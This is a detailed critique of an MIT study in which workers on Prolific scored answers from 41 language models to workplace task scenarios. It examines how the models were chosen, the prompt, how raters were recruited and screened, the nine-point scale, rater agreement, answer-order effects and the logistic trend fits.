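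The 41 models don't include prominent ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), or any from xAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were among the strongest models of 2024. The study's trend follows the best tested models of each quarter, so leaving them out may make the trend start too low and progress since then look too fast.

### Why test old and small models?

An employer choosing a model in late 2025 would hardly have considered Llama 2, which is two years older than GPT-5. But the researchers wanted to know how much models gain from being newer and how much from being bigger, and a company's best model is often both. To separate the two effects, they needed large old models and small new ones as well. The July lists include every combination:

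| | Over 100 billion parameters | 100 billion or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Released 2023–24 | 6 models | 10 models |
| Released 2025 | 14 models | 11 models |

When the researchers estimated the effects of model size and release date together, each was somewhat smaller than when estimated alone, as one would expect if size and date are correlated.

The drawback of testing 41 models is that each gets fewer evaluations, about 1,480 on average, which is enough to estimate its success rate to within roughly 2.5 percentage points. If the researchers had tested only five leading models, each would have had about 12,000 evaluations and a margin of error of less than one point, but the study could not have measured a trend over two years. Including more models was probably the right choice for a paper about the shape of AI progress.

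### Uncertain sizes and dates

The 100-billion-parameter dividing line is reliable only for open-weight models. Developers generally keep the sizes of proprietary models secret, and 13 of the 20 models in the "large" category are proprietary. Mertens and colleagues refer to "parameter estimates" but don't give a source for them. For instance, they count o4-mini as large and GPT-5 mini as small without explaining why.

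Size also overlaps with licence, since 13 of the 21 small models are open-weight. A gap between large and small models could partly reflect differences between the companies that make them. Repeating the comparison with only the open-weight models, seven large and 13 small, would avoid both problems but would leave less data.

Even a published size can be misleading, because some models use only part of their network for each word they write. GPT-OSS 120B uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, fewer than Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers count it as large because they classify models by total parameters.

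There are also problems with the dates. Mertens and colleagues classified Mistral Medium as an older model in the April version and as a newer one in July. They don't say which Mistral Medium they ran. If it was Mistral Medium 3, which Mistral dates to 7 May 2025, the July classification is correct. Its size is less clear. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, notes that customers can run it themselves on as few as four graphics processors, but four can hold a model with more or fewer than 100 billion parameters. Moving one model out of 41 barely changes the comparison of old and new models, and Mistral Medium isn't used to calculate the trend.

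The July version also introduced an error. It includes Claude Opus 4.1 among the frontier models for the second quarter of 2025, but Anthropic announced that model on 5 August in *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). The April version had it only in the third quarter. The researchers may have confused it with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, which came out in May. If the release date in the underlying data is right, the mistake affects only the separate estimate for the second quarter, because the main trend line uses each model's own release date and Opus 4.1 belongs in the frontier sample anyway for the third quarter.

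OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the researchers first count it as a frontier model in the fourth quarter of that year, one quarter after the smaller GPT-4o mini. Using a later update of GPT-4o would explain this, but their lists give only the general name, so readers can't tell from them which version was tested.

### Which five models answered each scenario

Scoring all 41 models on every scenario, instead of five, would have taken about 495,000 evaluations for the July data.

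Mertens and colleagues give no rule for choosing the five models. They describe the five groups in the table as being "for sampling during data collection", which suggests they took one model from each, but they may have used the groups only to choose the 41. They are also inconsistent about how many answers they generated, with all 41 models answering each scenario in one passage and only five in another.

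In the published counts, the 20 models that appear on the frontier list in at least one quarter have 31,596 evaluations, or about 1,580 each. The other 21 have about 1,390 each. Drawing five models at random from all 41 would have given every model about 1,480 evaluations. Drawing one at random from each group would have given the frontier models almost the same average, about 1,490.

One explanation is that the researchers deliberately favoured stronger models, which would raise the overall success rate by less than half a percentage point. Another is that some answers from weaker models never reached the workers, perhaps because they were unusable. If those answers should have counted as failures, the 60% success rate could be about two percentage points too high.

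Any given pair of models rarely answered the same scenario. If models were drawn at random, a pair would appear together in only about 150 of the roughly 12,000 rating sessions. A ranking of individual models would therefore depend mostly on answers to different tasks, scored by different people.

### One prompt and a 700-word limit

Every model received the same instructions. The prompt gave it an occupation, told it that it was responsible for the O*NET task, and then presented the scenario. The answer had to:

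- keep a professional, constructive tone
- use headings, lists or numbering to make it easy to read
- consist entirely of HTML, the code behind web pages
- run to no more than 700 words, and fewer if possible

The researchers presumably asked for HTML so that the survey could display every answer with headings and tables. A weak model that made mistakes in the HTML could lose points for formatting alone. The prompt did not mention that workers would judge whether a manager could use the answer without edits.

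The researchers used one prompt and each model's default settings so that differences in the scores would reflect the models rather than skill at writing prompts. This is also close to how a casual user works. A company automating a task would try several prompts, add examples of good work and keep whatever performed best, so the success rate is closer to what models achieve with little preparation than to their best performance. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's wording may have influenced the answers. They could have measured this by having workers score answers to a few hundred scenarios under two or three prompts.

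Default settings also differ between models. GPT-5 has a second entry with thinking enabled. The Claude models of that period each have only one entry, presumably without extended thinking, although Anthropic describes them as able to work with or without it. In its own tests of Opus 4.1, Anthropic used extended thinking of up to 64,000 tokens on several benchmarks. For one of them, it also added instructions on how to reason and allowed up to 100 steps. Because the model had this extra help, those scores are not directly comparable with the MIT results.

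The word limit saved the raters time. According to Mertens and colleagues, 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained models. This is only partial evidence, because the prompt also asked for shorter answers where possible, so a model may have planned a brief answer from the start. In the project manager's scenario, the 700-word limit allows fewer than 60 words for each of the 12 slides. The limit probably hurts answers to long tasks most, which would make success fall faster as task duration increases.

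### Chat answers and agents

Each model wrote a single reply, without tools or feedback. None worked as an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps until it finishes a job.

The scenario about training staff to use a new login system shows what this leaves out. Models were asked for a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The researchers' example of a bad answer has a heading for each, followed only by text that looks like a link. Their example of a good answer also lacks both, and instead has instructions for the trainer to share a link to a guide and send out a quiz. An agent could have written the guide and the quiz as separate files.

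Tests of leading models have moved towards this kind of work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, added a test in which models carry out multi-week office projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its overall index in October, it gave tests of agents more than half of the weight.

Single answers still suit the study's purpose better in some ways. Llama 2 and other early models are poor at using tools, so a comparison that includes models from 2023 needs a format that all 41 can handle. A worker can read a 700-word answer in a few minutes, but may have to open a folder of documents to judge an agent's work.

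Cost is another obstacle. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task for that model on the company's index. At that price, having one model answer the 12,078 scenarios would cost about $320,000, although most are probably much easier than the tasks in the index.

The choice of format hardly matters for a restaurant bill, which fits in one reply, but the study probably underestimates what an agent could do on work that consists of several documents or needs checking and revision.

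### The best models then and now

The 60% success rate is an average over all 41 models, so it depends on which models the researchers included. An answer from Llama 2 7B counts as much as one from GPT-5. On a task of typical length, the 25 models from 2025 succeed about 64% of the time, and the frontier models of late 2025 do better. Murray distinguishes the overall average from the frontier results, but many short summaries do not.

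Data collection ran from September 2025 to July 2026, and by the end even the newest model was almost a year old. When Fortune (2026) used the April results to describe "currently available models", the newest model in the test had been out for about eight months.

Claude Opus 4.1 shows how quickly a leading model falls behind. *Claude Opus 4.1*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, ranks it sixth of 133 models at its release and 97th of 240 in a later ranking. Epoch AI also lists METR's estimates that Opus 4.1 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that would take a person just under two hours, while the best model does so on tasks that would take a person more than 17 hours.

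In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fourth. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) instead put GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from 11 specialist fields, including finance, law and chip design. Mertens and colleagues tested none of these models, so the study's success rates for 2026 and later are projections from older models.

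## Recruiting workers and screening their responses

Mertens and colleagues found their raters on Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in online studies. They began collecting scores on 22 September 2025. Each rater had to:

- live in the United States
- have a Prolific approval rating of at least 75%, meaning that researchers had accepted at least three-quarters of their earlier submissions
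- have worked for at least six months in the occupation whose tasks they would rate

Neither version of the paper clearly states how many people took part. A note in the July version refers to 12,078 participants, but that is also the number of task instances, so the researchers were probably not counting distinct people. One person could have rated several tasks, perhaps in more than one occupation.

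### The entry requirements

The requirements are loose, probably because the study needs so many raters. The full plan calls for 23,072 usable rating sessions, or about 25 per occupation. At July's exclusion rate, the researchers would need to run about 40,000 sessions to get that many. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that Prolific has 101,954 active US workers. That averages 110 per occupation, but they are presumably spread unevenly, with many teachers and very few ship's captains.

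Other studies required higher approval ratings. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, required more than 98%. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of phishing emails, required 95% and at least 50 earlier submissions. A higher requirement might not have changed much, though, because the rating is a poor guide to how carefully someone works when researchers approve nearly everything. Sehgal's team obtained the Prolific records of 408 workers and found that researchers had approved 99.7% of the submissions these workers made without AI help.

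The six-month rule is harder to judge. According to the April version, the occupations in the full plan require two years of work experience on average. That is probably what employers expect of a new recruit, so a genuine rater may have had related experience before the six months began. Even so, six months is a short time to learn what a good nine-month leadership programme looks like. Newcomers may miss errors that a veteran would catch, and this would make the success rate too high. The rule also doesn't seem to exclude people who left the occupation years ago.

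A minimum of two or five years would have reduced this problem, but it might have left some occupations with no raters. A better solution would be to keep the six-month rule and publish success rates by level of experience. The researchers asked raters about their expertise relative to their peers, but used the answers only as a statistical control. In the July version, success rates were about four percentage points higher among raters who were 30 years older than otherwise similar raters. This is weak evidence against the worry about newcomers, since age is not the same as time in a job.

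### How the researchers checked experience

For most raters, the researchers relied on self-reported experience and "implicit validation checks", which appear to be the screens for careless or contradictory answers described below.

The researchers could directly verify the past work of some participants in some occupations. They found "no meaningful differences" between these people's responses and those of everyone else who passed the checks. This is the best evidence that the raters were who they claimed to be, but neither version gives the number of people verified, their occupations or the method. If the researchers verified 100 sessions, for example, chance alone could produce a gap of four percentage points in the success rate, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

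It would also matter more on some tasks than others. One rater marked down a restaurant bill because the model had charged two groups $6 each for a shared dish that cost $6 in total. Anyone careful with numbers could have spotted that error, but finding the flaws in a leadership programme probably takes experience of running one.

### What the researchers discarded

| Reason for exclusion | April version | July version |
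|---|---|---|
| Too little experience (share of people who tried to take part) | 21% | 13.7% |
| Failed two or more of four attention checks (share of participants) | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| All quality exclusions (share of collected data) | 34.6% | 43.0% |

The rows have different denominators and don't add up to a total. In July, the researchers described the 43% as "excluded and recollected", so they replaced the discarded data with new responses.

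The share of people who failed the experience rule fell after the April version. If attempts rose in line with evaluations, about 11% of later applicants failed it, roughly half the earlier rate. The researchers may have become better at inviting the right people, or applicants may have learned which answer would let them in.

An attention check is a question with an obvious answer, included to catch people who aren't reading. The researchers allowed one failure out of four. They also removed participants who:

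- gave very similar scores to all the answers
- gave implausible estimates of how long the task takes
- spent almost no time on the survey pages, or showed no activity there
- contradicted themselves

These four rules seem to account for most of the discarded data, but neither version gives the thresholds for score similarity or speed. The researchers also appear to have tightened or reapplied the rules between versions, because the April data include 12,930 evaluations from before 4 February 2026, while the July data include only 12,640 from the same period.

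The rule about similar scores is the riskiest because it excludes data based on the ratings, which are also the study's outcome measure. A bored rater may give every answer an 8, but an attentive rater may do the same after reading five good answers to an easy task. Suppose the researchers discarded honest sessions in which all five answers passed, and these would have made up 5% of the data. Restoring them would raise the success rate from 60% to 62%. Restoring honest sessions in which every answer failed would lower it, so the net effect on the average may be small.

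The rule could have more effect on the relationship between success and task duration. If models do better on short tasks, sessions full of good scores should be more common on short tasks, and sessions full of bad scores more common on long ones. Deleting both would make success on short and long tasks look more similar, and the study's main finding is that they are similar.

But keeping careless raters would push the results in the same direction. Someone who picks scores from 1 to 9 at random passes a third of the answers, whatever the task. So it is hard to know in advance how strict the screening rules should be. The researchers could settle the question by publishing their main results with and without each rule.

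### Raters who failed one attention check

In the July data, 24,680 of the 60,845 evaluations (41%) come from people who failed one of the four checks. A simple model of occasional lapses fits the figures well. If every participant had a 15% chance of failing each check, about 41% of those who stayed in the study would have failed one, and about 11% of all participants would have failed two or more, close to the actual exclusion rate of 11.6%. If this model is right, exclusion depended partly on luck.

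Mertens and colleagues compared the raters who failed one check with those who failed none. They measured the slope, which is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

| | Failed no checks | Failed one check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 36,165 | 24,680 |
| Slope | −0.267 | −0.272 |
| Change in log-odds for each year later a model came out | 0.414 | 0.336 |

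The slopes are almost identical. If the people who failed a check had often scored at random, their slope would have been closer to zero. So this kind of inattention doesn't seem to explain why task duration has so little effect.

Raters who failed one attention check registered about a fifth less progress between older and newer models than raters who failed none, a gap too large to attribute to chance. They were more generous to older models but judged newer ones about the same. On a task of median length (2 hours 45 minutes), the estimated success rates based on their ratings are 49% for a model from mid-2023 and 66% for one from August 2025, compared with 45% and 66% for raters who failed no checks.

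Using only the raters who failed no checks would make the estimated yearly improvement across all 41 models about 8% larger in log-odds. The researchers don't report the same comparison for the frontier models they used for their projections, so it is unclear whether including the other raters makes those projections slightly too slow.

### Who is missing

In April, Mertens and colleagues compared their sample with the 900 or so occupations they plan to cover. The median wage, presumably hourly, was $29 in the sample and $33 in the full set. Occupations that require postgraduate education were slightly under-represented. The sample also had too much white-collar work and too little blue-collar work. Office support, a low-paid white-collar job family, was one of the three largest in the April data, which is consistent with both the lower median wage and the excess of white-collar work.

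The July version omits this comparison and the April warning that hard-to-survey jobs may be harder to automate, although 42% of eligible tasks still had no ratings.

Some gaps across job families narrowed between April and July. The share of evaluations from Life, Physical, and Social Science rose from 3.5% to 6.2%, and the share from Production rose from 1.1% to 2.3%. But the share from Legal fell from 1.5% to 1.0%.

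The overall success rate stayed at 60% as the researchers reached more occupations. This is some evidence against the April warning, because if it were right, harder-to-reach workers should have pulled the rate down. But the remaining tasks may belong to the workers who are hardest to recruit. If models succeeded on only 50% of those tasks, the rate for the whole pool would be about 56%.

People on Prolific may also differ from others in the same job. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), which used a German sample, warns that Prolific respondents are likely to be younger, more left-leaning and more educated than the population. A mechanic who does online surveys may judge a written report by different standards than other mechanics do, though it isn't obvious whether they would be higher or lower.

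### False claims of occupation

Prolific records when a member joined and how many of their submissions researchers have approved. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026) explains that members report most other details themselves, including their employment. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns that Prolific remains vulnerable to "misclassified expertise" even under strict controls. There seems to be no good estimate of how often members claim a job they have never done.

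*Beyond the Prank* (2026) is an interview study of people who deliberately waste scammers' time. To check their screening, the researchers interviewed two applicants who had failed it, and both turned out to be frauds. The researchers also rejected three people who claimed expertise in every kind of scam on the list. They recommend hiding the entry criteria so that applicants can't tailor their answers.

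About one in seven people failed the MIT study's experience rule, which is mildly reassuring because anyone who knew the rule and wanted the money could have claimed six months of experience. The researchers could also have looked for people who claimed several unrelated occupations, but neither version of the paper mentions such a check.

Other researchers have used stricter tests. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of software professionals, supplemented Prolific's screening with its own checks of each person's stated role, years of experience and activities. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) included questions about programming to identify people without the right background.

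Writing such questions for 900 occupations would take a lot of work. The MIT researchers could instead have inserted an answer with a serious professional error into a few hundred sessions and counted how many raters rejected it.

### Raters who use AI

A rater could paste the scenario and all five answers into ChatGPT and copy its scores. The ratings would then come from a language model, which might have written one of the answers.

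Prolific workers probably rarely use ChatGPT to complete their submissions. Sehgal's team compared 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. Most of the workers (68%) had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

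The rate of AI use in the MIT study could be higher. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies, and an MIT rater may have had to read up to 3,500 words of answers. They also saw only ChatGPT histories, although three-quarters of the workers regularly used another AI service. But they chose people who used ChatGPT every week, which probably raised their estimate.

In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin looked for signs of AI use in a survey about drones, mainly by recording when people copied and pasted. They flagged four of 50 people on Prolific, one of 50 who took a longer version, and none of the 50 they had asked not to use AI. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform for paid online work, they flagged 84%. Choosing Prolific was therefore probably the MIT study's most effective safeguard against AI use. Asking raters not to use AI would also have been easy, but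 neither version of the MIT paper mentions doing so.

The study's other checks offer limited protection:

| Check | False occupation | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 75% approval rating | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help, since researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions |
| Self-reported experience | Stops only honest people | No help |
| Attention checks | Catch only careless impostors | AI can pass ordinary ones |
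| Time and activity on the page | Catch only impostors who rush | Weak, since suspected AI users in the drone survey were no faster than others |
| Similar or contradictory answers | May catch some | May catch some |
| Direct verification | Strong, but covers only some raters | No help |

Prolific's own detector for AI-written text checks only open-ended answers, so it would miss a copied score. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal's team found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

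A fair amount of fraud might not change the overall result much. When de Souza Santos and colleagues removed suspicious responses from four surveys recruited mainly on Prolific, the numerical findings stayed mostly the same. If one in ten sessions in the MIT study came from an impostor or an AI user, and those sessions had an 80% success rate, removing them would lower the overall rate from 60% to about 58%.

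The risk is greater for individual occupations. Each had only about 25 planned sessions, so one persistent impostor could supply a large share of the scores. Without a count of distinct raters, nobody outside the project can tell whether that happened.

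## How workers scored the answers

### One rating session

Once workers had passed the experience check, they went through a rating session in roughly this order:

1. They picked a task from a list for their occupation.
2. They read one instance of it and confirmed that it was clear, realistic and representative.
3. They read answers from five different models and scored each from 1 to 9.
4. They said whether they had enough information and context to judge the answers.
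5. They reported how long the task would take a person, how difficult it is and how often it comes up in the job.

Workers probably picked tasks they knew well, which should make their scores better informed. They also estimated how long the tasks take, usually after reading the answers. Errors in these estimates mainly affect the curve of success against task length.

The researchers did not tell workers that AI had written the answers, since knowing this could make people harsher or more lenient. Some workers probably guessed anyway. All five answers followed the same layout instructions, and one published answer, a staff roster for a hotel, refers to "the given task scenario", a phrase a hotel manager would be unlikely to use. Neither version of the paper mentions asking workers who or what they thought wrote the answers.

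### The nine-point scale

Workers had to judge how a hypothetical manager would see each answer. Mertens and colleagues don't reprint the questionnaire, so the exact wording of the question is unknown, but the April version gives the label for each score:

| Score | What the answer needs | How the researchers interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting over from scratch | AI does not replace the worker's effort |
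| 2 | Changes to almost everything | Same |
| 3 | Changes to most elements | Same |
| 4 | Major edits | AI helps, but a person has to revise |
| 5 | Moderate edits | Same |
| 6 | Minor edits | Same |
| 7 | No edits, minimally sufficient | AI could do the task alone |
| 8 | No edits, average quality | Same |
| 9 | No edits, superior quality | Same |

Asking what a manager would accept encourages workers to consider a decision people really make at work rather than their own taste. But managers sometimes accept flawed work because they don't check it, so a worker who finds an error has to decide whether to score the answer as a careful manager or a busy one would.

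The scale also switches from measuring how much repair an answer needs (scores 1 to 6) to measuring how good it is (scores 7 to 9). As a result, an excellent report with one wrong date should get a 6 because it needs a minor edit, while a dull report that a manager would just about accept gets a 7.

### Why 7 counts as success

That ordering makes sense for a study of automation, because nobody will correct the date if the report goes out unread. Mertens and colleagues use 7 as their main threshold because it is the lowest score at which a person has nothing left to do. The difference between a 6 and a 7 matters much less to a company that reviews everything.

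| Threshold | Share of answers reaching it (July) | Share with exactly that score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 60.0% | 10.3% |
| 8 or more | 49.7% | 22.7% |
| 9 | 27.0% | 27.0% |

The last column, calculated by subtracting each threshold's share from the one above it, shows that few answers scored exactly 7. In the July data, 83% of the successful answers scored 8 or 9, and the April curves imply much the same for a task of median length. Fortune made a common mistake when it reported that models "scored a 7" in roughly 65% of tasks, under a headline saying that AI is mostly just "minimally sufficient".

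Most of the failed answers were still useful after editing. The average score was 6.92, which means that the answers below 7 averaged about 4.9, close to "moderate edits". At most a tenth of all answers scored 3 or lower, so at least 90% were usable as they stood or useful after editing. For a worker who wants help with a draft, that figure is more relevant than the 60% success rate.

An answer scored 8 is supposed to match the work of an average person in the job, but the workers had no human-written answers for comparison and had to rely on their memory of colleagues' work. The study also has no success rate for people. Managers send plenty of ordinary work back for changes, so employees given the same scenarios would presumably fall short of 100% too. Adding one human-written answer to a few hundred sessions would have shown how far short they fall.

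### The restaurant bill

The researchers published three pairs of good and bad answers. The simplest pair is for the restaurant bill task, in which a waiter has to write three checks by hand for a party of five because the till isn't working. It is 5:45 p.m., and appetisers are half price until 6. The tax is 8% on food and 10% on alcohol.

Two of the checks share a plate of calamari. Its normal price is $12, so it costs $6 in happy hour, and each check should show $3. The bad answer puts $6 on both:

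| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check A: burger ($14), pasta ($16) and half the calamari | $33.00 | $36.00 |
| Check A: 8% tax on food | $2.64 | $2.88 |
| Check A: two cocktails ($22) with 10% tax | $24.20 | $24.20 |
| Check A: total | $59.84 | $63.08 |
| Check B: salmon ($22) and free nachos with 8% tax, minus a $15 gift card | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| Check C: half the calamari with 8% tax | $3.24 | $6.48 |
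| Check C: beer ($6) with 10% tax | $6.60 | $6.60 |
| Check C: total | $9.84 | $13.08 |

The model halved the price once instead of twice, so the party pays $6.48 too much and check C is a third higher than it should be. Correcting this means changing eight numbers. One worker might call that a minor edit and another a moderate one, but the answer fails under either rating.

Mertens and colleagues don't give the scores for this pair, only the worker's comment that the bad answer contained factual errors. Checking the sums confirms this, but a worker might not check them because the bad bill is neatly laid out and looks fine at a glance.

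### Plans whose faults appear only in use

The hotel roster is harder to judge. The task is to write a weekend schedule for a 150-room hotel, with a limit of 760 working hours, two housekeepers off sick on Saturday, a wedding and a broken lift. The researchers explain that the bad answer is hard to read and doesn't show the hours behind its claim to be within the limit, while the good answer lists every shift in tables.

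The shifts add up to 514 hours in the good roster and 402 in the bad one. Both are well within the limit, so the claim in the bad roster was true. Its more serious weakness may be having only eight housekeepers a day for about 138 occupied rooms, compared with 12 to 14 in the good roster. An experienced hotel manager might notice this on paper. Otherwise, the shortage would become obvious on Saturday afternoon, when guests were waiting for rooms.

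The proposal for a nine-month leadership programme is even harder to verify. A worker can check that it stays within the $150,000 budget, but the scenario also requires measures of promotion and readiness after six and 12 months. The worker has to predict those results from a proposal of at most 700 words.

Experts can be poor at such predictions. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas for projects in language processing. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. Each researcher received an idea at random within their preferred topics and spent about 100 hours on it. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10, and the team compared these scores with earlier ones for the ideas alone:

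| Overall score | Idea on paper | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by two points and scores for the human ideas fell by 0.6, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's score on paper was only weakly related to its score after the work was done.

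Scores in the MIT study may well drop too if the plans are carried out, but probably by a different amount, because new research ideas fail more often than staff training plans and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. A language model can write a plan that reads well but doesn't work, and the MIT workers saw only the plan. The success rate is therefore probably too high for plans and programmes, but it should be more accurate for bills and other work that a reader can check.

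### One worker per answer

Nearly every answer was scored by only one worker. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues write that the same expert evaluated all five answers to an instance. The July data contain 12,169 sessions for 12,078 instances, so a second worker rated at most 91 instances, less than 1% of the total.

Neither version reports how often two workers agree, and readers cannot calculate it. If the surplus sessions are repeats using the same answers, the researchers have two scores for about 455 answers, enough for a rough estimate.

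Using one worker per answer is a reasonable use of a limited budget. For an average across thousands of tasks, a new task usually adds more information than a second rating of an old one. Having the same worker score all five answers also keeps the comparison between models fair, because a lenient worker raises all five scores. But a single worker can miss errors. In the bad answer about training staff to use a new login system, the model suggests sign language interpretation, although the scenario mentions an attendee who is visually impaired, not deaf. Neither the worker's published comments nor the researchers' explanation mentions this error.

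How much workers would disagree probably depends on the task. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people gave almost identical scores to exam answers about computer commands, which are the same kind of work as the restaurant bill. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.949.

The leadership programme has more in common with the conversations in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), which tested conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of calibration, two experts agreed only moderately about those conversations, with a kappa between 0.45 and 0.64, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for business cases were even less consistent in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). Only 46.7% of pairs of human scores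 were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one case, graders using different criteria gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%. The MIT workers had the labels on the scale, but neither version mentions a marking guide or a practice round.

Random disagreement does not simply cancel out in a pass rate. Suppose two workers would agree on pass or fail for 71% of answers, which is how often experts agreed in *GDPval* (2025) when comparing pieces of finished work. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, each worker misjudges about 17.6% of answers, because 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A measured success rate of 60% would then correspond to a true rate of

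(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 65%.

By the same formula, Legal would stay at 50%, while Installation, Maintenance, and Repair would rise from 69% to 79%. These figures illustrate how random mistakes pull every rate towards 50% and make real differences look smaller. They are not better estimates of the success rates, because the real level of disagreement is unknown. Measuring it by having new workers repeat 500 sessions would have added about 4% to the July data collection.

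### The order of the answers

Workers saw the five answers in a fixed order until 4 February 2026, after which the researchers randomised the order. Fixed-order data make up 75% of the April evaluations (12,930 of 17,205) and 21% of the July ones (12,640 of 60,845).

Order can affect scores because the first answer sets a standard for the rest, and because a tired worker may read the fifth less carefully. The researchers don't say what the fixed order was. If the large models always came first, their scores would reflect both their quality and their position.

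Mertens and colleagues compared the slopes of success against task duration:

| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | −0.340 | −0.361 |
| Random order | −0.223 | −0.243 |
| All data, uncorrected | −0.311 | −0.269 |
| All data, corrected for order | −0.305 | −0.263 |

Under the July slopes, a success rate of 60% would fall by about nine percentage points in the fixed-order data and six in the random-order data. This difference is too large to be chance, but order may not be the cause, because the mix of occupations also changed during the study. The researchers correctly note that the random-order data strengthen their conclusion that task length has little effect.

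Their correction is less convincing. They estimated how the average score varied with position in each period, shifted the fixed-order scores to what they would have been in random order, and counted again how many reached 7. The formula in both versions is

corrected score = score + β + γ,

where β is the average gap between the two periods and γ is the effect of the answer's position in the fixed-order data. Adding γ would double the position effect, not remove it. The researchers probably meant δ, their symbol for the difference in position effects between the two periods, in which case this is only a slip in the notation.

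Even with the right symbol, the correction has another problem. Workers gave whole-number scores, so lowering them by 0.1 turns every 7 into a failure, but raising them by 0.1 doesn't turn any 6 into a success. This may be why the correction seems to move the success rate in the wrong direction. For a task of median length, the April coefficients imply a success rate of 59.8% in the fixed-order data and 61.5% in the random-order data, so correcting the fixed-order scores should raise the overall rate slightly, if it changes it at all. Instead, the overall rate falls from 60.2% to 57.5%. In July, it falls only from 60.4% to 59.6%, because fixed-order scores are a smaller part of the data.

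Leaving out the fixed-order scores would be simpler. The remaining 48,205 evaluations need no correction and give a success rate of about 61% at the median length.

### Whether presentation raises scores

The good hotel roster had better tables as well as more staff, and the worker may have rated it higher for either reason. Clear tables make a roster more useful because people have to read it. But workers could also pass an answer with weak content because of its headings, length or confident prose.

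Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, partly by examining 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection of human preferences. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure was 54.4% when only one contained a lot of jargon. These figures don't prove bias, because the answers with lists may also have been better.

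The team tested for bias more directly in a separate experiment. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For every feature except vagueness, they were recruited from Prolific, like the workers in the MIT study.

On average across the five features, people slightly preferred the answers without the exaggerated feature. The exception was list formatting, which people favoured about as strongly as reward models (programs trained to predict human preferences) did. Language models acting as judges were easier to sway than people, especially by vagueness and flattery. They preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time.

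These results support the MIT researchers' decision to use human raters, and suggest that padding and jargon are less of a concern than layout. But the results come from short questions on topics such as the health benefits of exercise, and people were choosing between two answers rather than deciding whether one was good enough for a manager.

The MIT prompt told every model to use headings, lists or numbering and to stay within 700 words, which reduces the risk that layout or length skews comparisons between models. It does less to protect the overall success rate, since good formatting could raise every model's scores. Older and smaller models may also have followed the layout instructions less well, in which case some of the measured progress since 2023 is better formatting. The researchers have the text of every answer, so they could check this by adding counts of words, headings and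 lists to the regression and seeing how much of the gap between old and new models remains.

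## From scores to success rates, trends and projections

Mertens and colleagues turned each score into a 1 if it was 7 or more out of 9, and a 0 if it was lower. The average of these is the 60% success rate. The researchers also fitted curves to the ones and zeros to see how success depends on task length and on a model's age. The study's doubling times and its projections for 2029 and 2030 come from those curves.

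### Log-odds and the logistic curve

The curves use log-odds rather than percentages. A 60% success rate means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 gives log-odds of about 0.41. Log-odds are zero at a 50% success rate and negative below it.

A straight line through percentages would eventually go past 100%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so researchers can fit a straight line to them and then convert the result back to percentages, where it becomes an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. This is the logistic curve, and the conversion is

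Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the log-odds. The same change in log-odds is worth more percentage points in the middle of the curve than near the ends. Adding 0.4 raises a success rate of 50% to 60%, but a success rate of 90% only to 93%.

### Success and task duration

The study's first equation is

probability of success = Λ(α + β × log10 T),

where T is the task duration, α sets the height of the curve and β is the slope. Since log10 T goes up by one whenever T rises tenfold, β is the change in log-odds for a task that takes ten times as long. Using log10 T also keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the fit. (The mean duration in the July data is 10.6 hours, but the median is only 2.75.)

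In July, α was 1.017 and β was −0.269. If the success rate starts at 60%, making the task ten times longer lowers the log-odds from 0.405 to 0.136, which reduces the success rate by 6.6 percentage points to 53.4%.

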